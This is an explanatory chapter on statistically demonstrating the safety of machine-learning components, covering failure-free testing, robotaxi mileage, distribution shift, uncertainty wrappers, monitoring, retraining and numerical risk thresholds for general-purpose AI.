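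### Road miles and robotaxi fleets

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Testing the rates of less severe outcomes would take much less driving.

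| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Fleets have since covered distances that seemed impractical in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same cities. They found about 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 85% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% interval for the serious crashes is wide, from 39% to 99%, because human drivers would have had only about a dozen over that distance.

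Crashes and injuries are therefore frequent enough to measure, and serious injuries are only now becoming so. Deaths were still too rare at 127 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25% chance of causing none. The fleet had added about 31 million miles in three months. At that pace, 275 million miles takes a little over two years, and the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would take about 70 years.

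Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The current version's record would be much shorter under the strict rule that every change makes a new component. The comparison with human drivers is still useful to a regulator who wants to know how the whole service has performed across updates.

### Starting from a stated belief

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to combine development evidence with failure-free operation. They distrust the standard "uninformative" priors, warning that both the uniform prior, which Betschinske and colleagues recommend for road tests, and Jeffreys' prior can introduce a dangerously optimistic bias when failures are rare or absent. They therefore ask the assessor for only a partial prior belief, such as a confidence θ that the PFD is no worse than some value ε, and then assume the least favourable prior distribution that fits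 it.

Suppose that the target is a PFD of p = 0.01, and the assessor judges from the development evidence that the PFD is at most 0.001 with confidence θ. In the worst case, a good network has a PFD of exactly 0.001 and a bad one is only just above 0.01, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n demands without failure, the confidence that the target is met is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

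| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 0.001 | Failure-free demands to be 95% sure of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 80% confident saves about two-fifths of the 299 demands, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than 299. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, because they already believe the conclusion. The saving comes entirely from this prior confidence, so the assessor has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues would base it on evidence from each stage of development, including formal checks that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. No established method converts such checks into a figure like 80%.

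A single failure is also more damaging here than in the ordinary test. The claim "at most 0.001" allows for a PFD of zero, which one failure rules out. In the worst case, the assessor's prior confidence in the claim was all placed on zero, so the failure leaves no support for it. To make any use of a test with failures, the assessor must also set a lower bound on the PFD. For a trained network, a natural candidate is the Bayes error, which development cannot remove.

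### Bounds from learning theory

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose putting a generalisation bound into the hazard analysis in place of the measured error rate. Such a bound has the form

true error ≤ measured error + margin

and holds with a probability that the engineer chooses. If it is too high for the tolerable hazard rate, the team adds data, trains again and recalculates.

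For a finished network and a fresh test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin directly. Pai used it for the No Entry signs, where a tolerance of 0.012 called for 26,393 samples. The sample size grows with the square of the precision:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²)

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. A margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence needs about 1.5 million samples. The failure-free test needs only 2,995 to support an error rate of 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality is so much more demanding because it has to hold even for a network that is wrong half the time, when results vary most from sample to sample.

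Bounds calculated from the training data are far looser, since they must also cover every other network that training might have produced. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the simplest version of the theory needs about 10¹³ examples for a margin of 0.001. With 1.5 million examples, the margin exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

Newer bounds are better, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that these still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude. The bounds tend to rank networks in the right order, so a developer could use them to choose among candidates. The proposal also assumes that the training data, the test data and the situations in service all follow one distribution. Kaindl and Kramer point out that adding difficult examples until the bound looks good may break that assumption.

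### Tests over input classes

Gleirscher and colleagues, who designed the six-channel freight train, tried to learn more from each test image by looking inside the network. They considered plain random sampling unsuitable for small error probabilities, citing an estimate of 10¹³ images for an error probability of 10⁻¹². Instead, they divided all possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing along the way. A test then has to include at least one image from every class.

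Working out how many images this takes is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random packets of cards until they have the full set. Peleska and colleagues invented an example with ten types of obstacle, at most two of them on the track at once, which gave 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. Covering every class would take 52,617 random images on average, and 90,000 were enough in all their simulations. With five batches of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total, they obtained an upper bound of about 0.021 on a miss rate of 0.02, at 99.9% confidence.

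Peleska and colleagues calculated that plain sampling would need about 370,000 images to estimate a miss rate of 0.04 to within 0.001 at the same confidence. The class-based test therefore needs more images, but it has the advantage of coverage, since a plain sample does not ensure that the images exercise all the ways the network reaches an answer.

They also estimated that a class missed by the whole test could appear in up to about one image in 100,000. The failure-free formula gives a similar limit of about one in 150,000 for a class not seen in 450,000 images.

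The method assumes that engineers can find the classes reliably and that the true content is the same throughout each class. It also needs hundreds of thousands of independent obstacle images. No public collection of images of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time, so Peleska and colleagues expected to rely heavily on artificially altered images. Both test sizes are manageable only because each channel is allowed to miss 4% of obstacles, and that allowance depends on the six channels failing independently.

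### Simulating the rare cases

A simulator can produce rare situations on request. Engineers then have to reweight the results to match real frequencies, as they do with a test set that contains extra dangerous events. Importance sampling weights each failure by the probability of its scenario in normal operation divided by the scenario's probability in the test.

Suppose that a dangerous kind of cut-in happens on one motorway trip in 10,000, and that the car fails to cope with 1% of these. The true failure rate is one in a million trips, so ordinary sampling would produce one failure per million runs on average. Engineers instead draw half of 10,000 simulated trips from the dangerous cut-ins and see about 50 failures. Each has a weight of about 0.0002, and

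50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes a testing method that first uses a statistical model to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure. Some of the tests then concentrate on that region, while the rest follow normal operation in case the model is wrong. The method gives an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. In trials on a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, its bounds were tighter than those from ordinary sampling.

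A bound is harder to obtain than an estimate. In the motorway example, the other 5,000 trips came from normal driving and contained no failures outside the dangerous cut-ins. The failure-free formula therefore bounds the rate of all other failures at about 0.0006, 600 times the estimate. The engineers can safely claim a rate of one in a million only if they have separate grounds for believing that the car fails nowhere else. According to DNV, the guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and the right distribution of normal operation. For a network that processes camera images, the simulator must reproduce every image detail that might affect the output.

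### Wrong labels

All these counts assume that the tester knows the right answer for every input. For images, that answer is usually a label a person added, and people make mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets.

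Suppose a test set has label errors in 0.1% of images, and a developer wants to claim a miss rate of 0.01%. On 100,000 images, even a perfect network would disagree with about 100 wrong labels and appear to have an error rate ten times the claim. The developer can have people re-examine every disagreement, which is practical because there are so few.

That check does not find cases where the label and the network are wrong in the same way. Suppose all 100,000 images show a person, and labellers overlooked 100 of them, mostly in poor light. The network misses ten of the people the labellers marked and ten of those they overlooked. The test shows ten misses, or 0.01%, but the true rate is 0.02%. Such shared errors are likely, because images that are hard for people are often hard for networks too.

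To find these errors, someone has to re-examine images on which the label and the network agree. If 29,956 randomly chosen images contain no wrong label, the failure-free formula gives 95% confidence that the remaining label error rate is at most 0.01%. Supporting a claimed miss rate of 0.01% would require a lower limit on label errors, and so more images. The second group of inspectors must also be able to see what the first group missed, for instance by using a laser scanner or earlier and later images. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by staging encounters, because they know where they put the obstacle.

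### Which levels direct testing can reach

For a low-demand function, testing with staged encounters is practical for SIL 1 and SIL 2, possible for SIL 3 if the project is well funded, and impractical for SIL 4 in most projects. At 20 encounters a day, the 299 needed for a PFD of 0.01, safe.trAIn's target, take about two weeks. The 2,995 for SIL 3 take five months, and the 29,956 for SIL 4 take about four years. The encounters have to be separate and occur in the same mix as in service, which is hard to arrange for snow or rare kinds of obstacle.

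Continuous functions need far more testing time. A hundred prototypes running day and night take four months to demonstrate SIL 1 and 3.4 years to demonstrate SIL 2. A thousand prototypes take 3.4 years for SIL 3 and 34 years for SIL 4. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 127 million miles come to about 5 million hours. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, the record would support a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on its rate, which is in the SIL 2 band.

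Products that sell in large numbers can demonstrate lower failure rates after release. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 300 million hours in ten months, enough to demonstrate the least strict failure rate in SIL 4. The manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged throughout and detect every failure, and the public would be exposed to the risk before the manufacturer had demonstrated the rate.

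These figures assume that the function under test can use the whole failure budget and that the target is the lenient end of each band. If the ML component may use only a tenth of the budget, each level needs ten times as much testing. Direct testing before release can then demonstrate up to SIL 2 for a low-demand function and SIL 1 for a continuous one.

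## Whether a measured rate holds when conditions change

A test supports a claimed failure rate only for the mix of situations in the test. Suppose that a train's obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 in ordinary conditions and one in ten in fog. If w is the share of obstacles that the train meets in fog, its overall miss rate is

(1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.1

| Share of obstacles met in fog | Miss rate | Level for a low-demand function |
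|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| 5% | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 0.011 | SIL 1 |
| 20% | 0.021 | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | none |

The network is the same in every row. Its chance of passing the 299-demand test for a PFD of 0.01 is 55% on a line where 1% of obstacles appear in fog and about 0.2% on a line where 20% do.

### How hardware rates vary

Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too. For chips, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius equation, which gives the factor by which failures speed up when the temperature rises from T₁ to T₂:

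factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on how the chip degrades. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, moving a controller from a cabinet at 55 °C to one at 85 °C makes these failures about eight times as frequent. Manufacturers also use the equation to shorten tests, since a few weeks in an oven can replace years of normal use.

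The stresses on hardware are mostly few, known and measurable, and the failure rate usually rises smoothly with them. Nobody has a comparable list of stresses for a neural network. Low sun, wet clothing or an unusual vehicle may each raise its error rate, and how much the image changes is a poor guide to how much the error rate rises. Engineers therefore have no single stress, like heat for hardware, that they could turn up to make all the rare errors appear sooner.

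### Which changes reweighting can correct

Distribution shift can mean several things, and engineers can correct the measured rate for only one of them by calculation.

| Change | Example | Can reweighting correct the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions in new proportions | A detector tested in fog and clear air moves to a foggier line | Yes, if the error rate in each condition and the new proportions are known |
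| New conditions | A detector tested from March to November meets snow | No, because there is no measured error rate for snow |
| A changed relation between input and correct answer | A machine runs faster, so a distance that was safe no longer is | No, because the old labels are now wrong |

Test results can be reweighted to estimate the error rate under new conditions, using the same weights as importance sampling. If fog goes from 1% to 20% of encounters, each test result in fog counts 20 times as much as before. Reweighting can't account for a situation that never came up in the test, because there are no results to weight. It also can't correct for a change in the right answers, because the old results were scored against the old answers. This can happen even when each situation is as common as before.

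The edition of TR 5469 from the Bureau of Indian Standards uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs, which covers the first two rows of the table. Its causes include the seasons and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. It calls the change in the last row "concept drift", and the faster machine is its example. (Its definition says that the inputs change as well, but in the example they stay the same.)

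Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the original test included only 100 obstacles in fog and the detector missed ten. The 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in fog is then about 0.16. Using 0.16 instead of 0.1 raises the overall rate from 0.002 to 0.0026 at 1% fog, and from 0.021 to 0.033 at 20% fog.

### A separate rate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, organise the evidence so that engineers can do this calculation. They divide the ODD into situations such as "rain at night", estimate the success rate in each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. They tried the method on a detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of American driving images.

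| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

Fog is so rare in the data that the poor result there barely affects the overall figure. Herd and colleagues attach an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2) to each estimate, where n is the number of observations. This is 0.083 for fog at dawn or dusk and 0.00008 for the whole collection. They conclude that the vehicle needs more testing in fog at dawn or dusk or should stay out of those conditions. The 22 observations already show a weakness. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall in fog is 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%.

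The method assigns each result to the situation it came from. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the result, for example counting 0.8 of a miss towards one situation and 0.2 towards another. Wrong assignments distort the estimates most where data are scarce. By the paper's formula, wrongly assigning 1% of the clear daytime results to fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated recall there from 0.25 to about 0.51.

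The error rate must also stay the same within each situation. If the rain in the test was mostly drizzle and the rain in service is mostly heavy, the result can be wrong even if the proportion of rain is right.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Smaller divisions reduce that problem. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and others, takes this to its limit. It cuts the whole input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The probability of an error on the next input is then

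λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate within that cell.

For the red and green points of the Siemens challenge, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two points of different colours, which is 0.004013, and make the cells slightly narrower. With sides of 0.004, this gives the 62,500 cells already mentioned.
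2. Estimate Opᵢ by placing a small bell curve over each known point and adding the curves up, a method called kernel density estimation.
3. Draw random points inside each cell and count how often the network gives the wrong colour.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add the products.

If the known points in a cell all have the same colour, the method treats that colour as correct for the whole cell. If they have different colours, it sets the cell's error rate to 1, the worst case. Empty cells are the main difficulty because they have no known correct answer. For these, the method treats the majority of the network's own answers as correct.

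| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Average weighted by probability in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the colours, where points are also most likely to fall. The weighted rate is therefore 1.6 times the unweighted one. (The paper prints an upper bound of 0.49% on this rate at 97.5% confidence. Its own formula and the variance it prints would give about 0.88%.)

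The weighted rate is also less than a third of the error on the test set, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the network's robustness. A less favourable explanation is the vote in the empty cells. If the network gets a whole cell wrong, the vote gives that cell the wrong colour and the method records almost no errors there. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error is a fair estimate and the cell-based estimate is too low. An assessor should want that gap explained before accepting the lower figure.

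The method is much harder to apply to images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and even halving the range of each number would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. For a simulated underwater inspection vehicle, Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They turned a random sample of the compressed images back into pictures and measured how often the detector was wrong when they altered each picture slightly. The rebuilt pictures kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. If murky water in the background causes the detector to miss objects, a profile built from those eight numbers could overlook the water.

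Dong and colleagues list learning the profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data as an unsolved difficulty. But their approach needs no labels to estimate how often each kind of input occurs, so an operator can keep the profile up to date from ordinary recordings and recalculate the rate when the profile changes.

### Testing a limit under each condition

A developer who does not know how often each condition will occur can try to meet the limit in every condition separately. The overall rate is an average of the rates in the separate conditions, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. This approach is demanding, because the developer of the obstacle detector could claim only a miss rate of 0.1, the rate in fog, however rare fog is.

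Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a limit met in one condition also holds in others, including potential triggering conditions such as rain. They used lidar recordings from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. For each dataset, they trained four networks to detect cars and treated disagreement among them, or low confidence, as a sign of uncertainty. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

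They chose the threshold on data from one condition so that, averaged over frames, at most 1% of accepted detections were wrong. A wrong detection here is a false alarm or a badly placed box, so the limit does not cover missed cars. They then applied the same threshold in another condition, comparing near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and one collection and its detector with the other. Each test could show that the limit held, show that it did not, or be inconclusive.

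When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. At the 1% limit, the clearest failure came from applying the nuScenes detector's threshold to the KITTI detector, which exceeded the limit in all five random splits of the data. Some changes in distance also exceeded the limit in some splits. Rain caused failures only at looser limits. With a threshold chosen for a 10% limit in clear weather, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain.

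A developer could easily have overlooked that rise, because the usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections went up slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. The score still ranked detections as well as before, but more of the detections were wrong, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames.

Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a change did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that rejects nearly everything raises few false alarms, but the car also fails to react to most of the vehicles around it. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

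The frames are not independent, since nuScenes frames half a second apart show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only five of the 240 tests gave a definite answer, all at the 10% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 299 error-free recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, for each condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain. Counted by recording, the data don't show whether the 1% limit holds when conditions change.

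### Uncertainty wrappers and the intended scope

Testing condition by condition still misses conditions that nobody has thought of. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, allows for them in the uncertainty wrapper, a separate model around the network that estimates how likely the network's current answer is to be wrong. Adler's *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* shows a wrapper that takes in a rain sensor and a GPS signal and reports, for example, an uncertainty of 32% at 95% confidence.

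*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) separates three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the trained model, the poor quality of a particular input, and use outside the intended scope. A decision tree in the uncertainty wrapper sorts inputs by factors such as rain. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that each end point of the tree has an uncertainty for one area of the scope. Another part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the system is outside its scope, for instance because GPS places the vehicle in the wrong country. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to series of measurements from one source, such as successive images of a sign.

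*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, by Michael Kläs and others at the institute, puts the chance of being out of scope into the failure calculation:

probability of a dangerous error ≤ u × (1 − s) + s

Here u is the upper bound on the error rate within the scope, and s is the chance of being outside it. The formula assumes that the network is always wrong outside its scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything out there.

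In one example, a network has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the probability of missing one without a warning must be below 0.002. Conditions would change if the vehicle crossed into France or the authorities redesigned the sign. If the probability of operating under such changed conditions, s, is 0.0005, it uses a quarter of the budget, and the tests have to show a miss rate of at most 0.0015.

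The wrapper can recover some of this. If it flags 85 of about 200 misses in a test, the developer can claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least 30% of misses, which raises the permitted miss rate to 0.0021. If half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad and GPS catches 99% of those, the permitted rate rises to 0.0025.

Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone can rarely supply s. They would combine fleet data with cautious expert estimates and let s grow over time as streets and signs change, so the approval would eventually expire. If s reached 0.0005 after one year and kept growing at that rate, it would use up the whole 0.002 after four years, even if the network never erred within its scope. For a SIL 4 function, s would have to stay below 0.0001, and it is hard to see what data could support an expert's estimate that low.

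### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many designs include a detector that warns when an input is unlike the training data, because a network often has no output for "none of these". *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign system trained on 41 classes that encountered a large blue direction board unlike its training examples. The system labelled the board "direction" with 52% confidence.

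One such detector, SafeML, measures the statistical distance between current inputs and the training data and calculates how likely a distance that large would be by chance. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) feeds SafeML's result into a risk model for a convoy of automated vehicles. The model is meant to distinguish a misclassified sign from a faulty sensor. The safe.trAIn project used a detector called PROWL, which stores typical features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags anything that matches none of them. Zeller reports that it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that trial. It can also flag a familiar object, such as a person, when its main features are hidden.

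Kläs and colleagues recommend detectors for unfamiliar inputs but consider it questionable to give them credit in the failure budget. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on familiar inputs. To measure how often it catches unfamiliar ones, they would need a representative sample of such inputs, which does not exist. A detector that catches every shopping cart in a trial may still miss a fallen drone. Simple checks such as GPS are different, because developers can estimate how often a vehicle crosses a border and how often GPS fails to detect the crossing.

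Even a good detector would raise many false warnings. If one input in 2,000 is out of scope, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest, it would raise about 48 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 inputs. If each warning slowed the train, the operator would soon want a less sensitive setting. This kind of detector also cannot detect concept drift when the inputs look the same as before.

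### How soon monitoring can notice a change

Zeller says that a machine learning system needs stricter field monitoring than a conventional one because conditions may shift. But monitoring a rare failure is slow. Suppose an operator has 100 trains with the obstacle detector from the first example, and each meets one dangerous obstacle a year. The expected number of misses across the fleet is 0.2 a year if 1% of these encounters happen in fog, and 2.1 if 20% do.

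The operator could decide to investigate after two misses within a year. At the old rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of years. After the change, it would have about a 62% chance of giving a warning within the first year. By then, two trains would have failed to detect a dangerous obstacle.

Smaller changes take far longer to notice. If the miss rate doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, the operator needs about 50 years of records to detect the change. Over that period, the operator would expect an average of 10 misses at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 misses would catch the change 84% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed.

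The operator can detect an increase in fog much sooner. If it investigates whenever two or more of 20 successive obstacles appear in fog, it has a 93% chance of noticing the change from 1% to 20%, with a false alarm rate below 2%. The fleet meets 20 obstacles in about ten weeks. A visibility sensor could show the change even sooner because it doesn't need obstacles. The operator would then reweight the known error rates without waiting for a miss. This works only for conditions that engineers have listed and tested.

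For other changes, the operator needs to track errors that are more frequent and less harmful than the dangerous ones. Herd and colleagues suggest running a component in "shadow mode", in which it processes real inputs but does not control anything. The operator could also count how often the detector misses people on platforms, whom a train passes many times a day. A sudden rise in these misses would be a useful warning, although misses on the track could increase without such a rise. Both methods need a reliable source of correct answers, such as a driver or a second sensor.

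### Evidence after retraining

When an operator finds a problem, the usual remedy is to retrain the network, which puts the earlier evidence in doubt. Pai writes the probability of error as Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), where 1(x) marks the inputs the network gets wrong and Pr(x) is the probability of each input. A change of conditions alters Pr(x), while retraining alters 1(x).

TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks, and that nobody can test these effects separately. Suppose the flame detector missed 30 of 10,000 test images and misses 20 after retraining, but eight of those 20 are fires that the old version detected. Its average miss rate has fallen, but it would now miss more fires at a plant where most fires resemble those eight.

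*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software that the reliability claim covers. It treats data from earlier versions of an ML component as probably unusable for such a claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Engineers can still run the new network on the old recordings, provided they did not use those recordings to choose its training data. This is harder for a system that controls a vehicle, because its decisions affect what the cameras record next.

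Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their example is an automated vehicle that has driven through winter without a failure and now needs approval for summer in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

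The assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to about 89.9%. The winter evidence does as much as about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence, because they cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

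Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also count retraining as a change of context, but leave changes to the system itself for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions related methods for evolving vehicles, which rely on the assumption that the new version is an improvement. That assumption is the hardest part to justify for a retrained network, as the eight newly missed fires illustrate.

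### Deliberate attacks

All these methods assume that the probability of an input doesn't depend on whether the network gets it wrong. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing inputs that cause errors. If a detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, a person who learns what makes it fail can cause the same failure for every passing train.

TR 5469 describes changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but completely alter a network's answer. Attackers can also put stickers on real objects. An attack designed for one network often works on networks with different architectures, so a second channel may fail too. Developers can train a network on such attacks or try to filter them out, but researchers have found ways around several published defences.

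The frequency of attacks depends on people's motives and what they know about the system, and it changes in response to the defences. Ten years without an attack are weak evidence that none will occur in the week after someone publishes a method. TR 5469 calls for designers to evaluate how an attack would affect functional safety and to consider who could carry it out and who would be harmed. A team can measure how often a particular sticker defeats the network, but it has no sound basis for estimating how many such stickers the system will encounter each year, which a failure budget would require.

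## What this implies for numerical risk thresholds on general-purpose AI

A failure budget applies to one safety function with a known purpose. Some researchers propose similar limits for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for a wide range of tasks. A company would estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a serious harm, such as a biological attack. If the estimate exceeded a stated risk threshold, the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

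### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk limits used in other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For AI, a threshold might cap how much a model raises the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

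Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Many accept a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for an individual, but they agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so an AI regulator has no standard figure to copy.

The regulator would also have to divide the total among hazards. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. This works because a launch has a short list of hazards, whereas nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model.

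Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A threshold applies to the harm itself, while a model's abilities or the computing power used in training are only proxies for it. Risk thresholds can put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale of risk, which helps a company direct its safety work to the larger risk. If the company sets the threshold in advance, it can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company also remains free to choose how to reduce the risk.

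The main objection to numerical risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate that suits it.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Risk thresholds would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a given ability could lead to harm, and work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded that level. It would then rely mainly on tests of ability, which are much easier to carry out than estimates of risk. If risk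 estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more optimistic about estimating the risk itself. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. In the AI version, assessors trace how each of a model's abilities, its knowledge and its access to tools could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, then combine the results in a report card.

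Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the usual method of calculating risk from component failure rates does not carry over to general-purpose AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour can also change with each round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee, which a fault tree drawn beforehand would omit. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for coarse probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

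Bands represent uncertainty better than a single figure, but the uncertainty grows when an assessor multiplies several estimates. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different experts about each. If each of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel, and a typical error is closer to a factor of 12. A SIL band spans a factor of 10, so even then the result could easily fall in the wrong band.

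### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to setting acceptance criteria for "systemic" risks and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these criteria are measurable risk tiers, based on the model's capabilities and fixed in advance. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the Code sets no common probability limit like aviation's one in a billion.

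The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from July 2026 also relies on capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not quantify "significantly". The threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but these measure what AI can do rather than the probability of harm.

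GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the policy's first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The current policy is less strict in this respect. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but did not define them by likelihood and severity.

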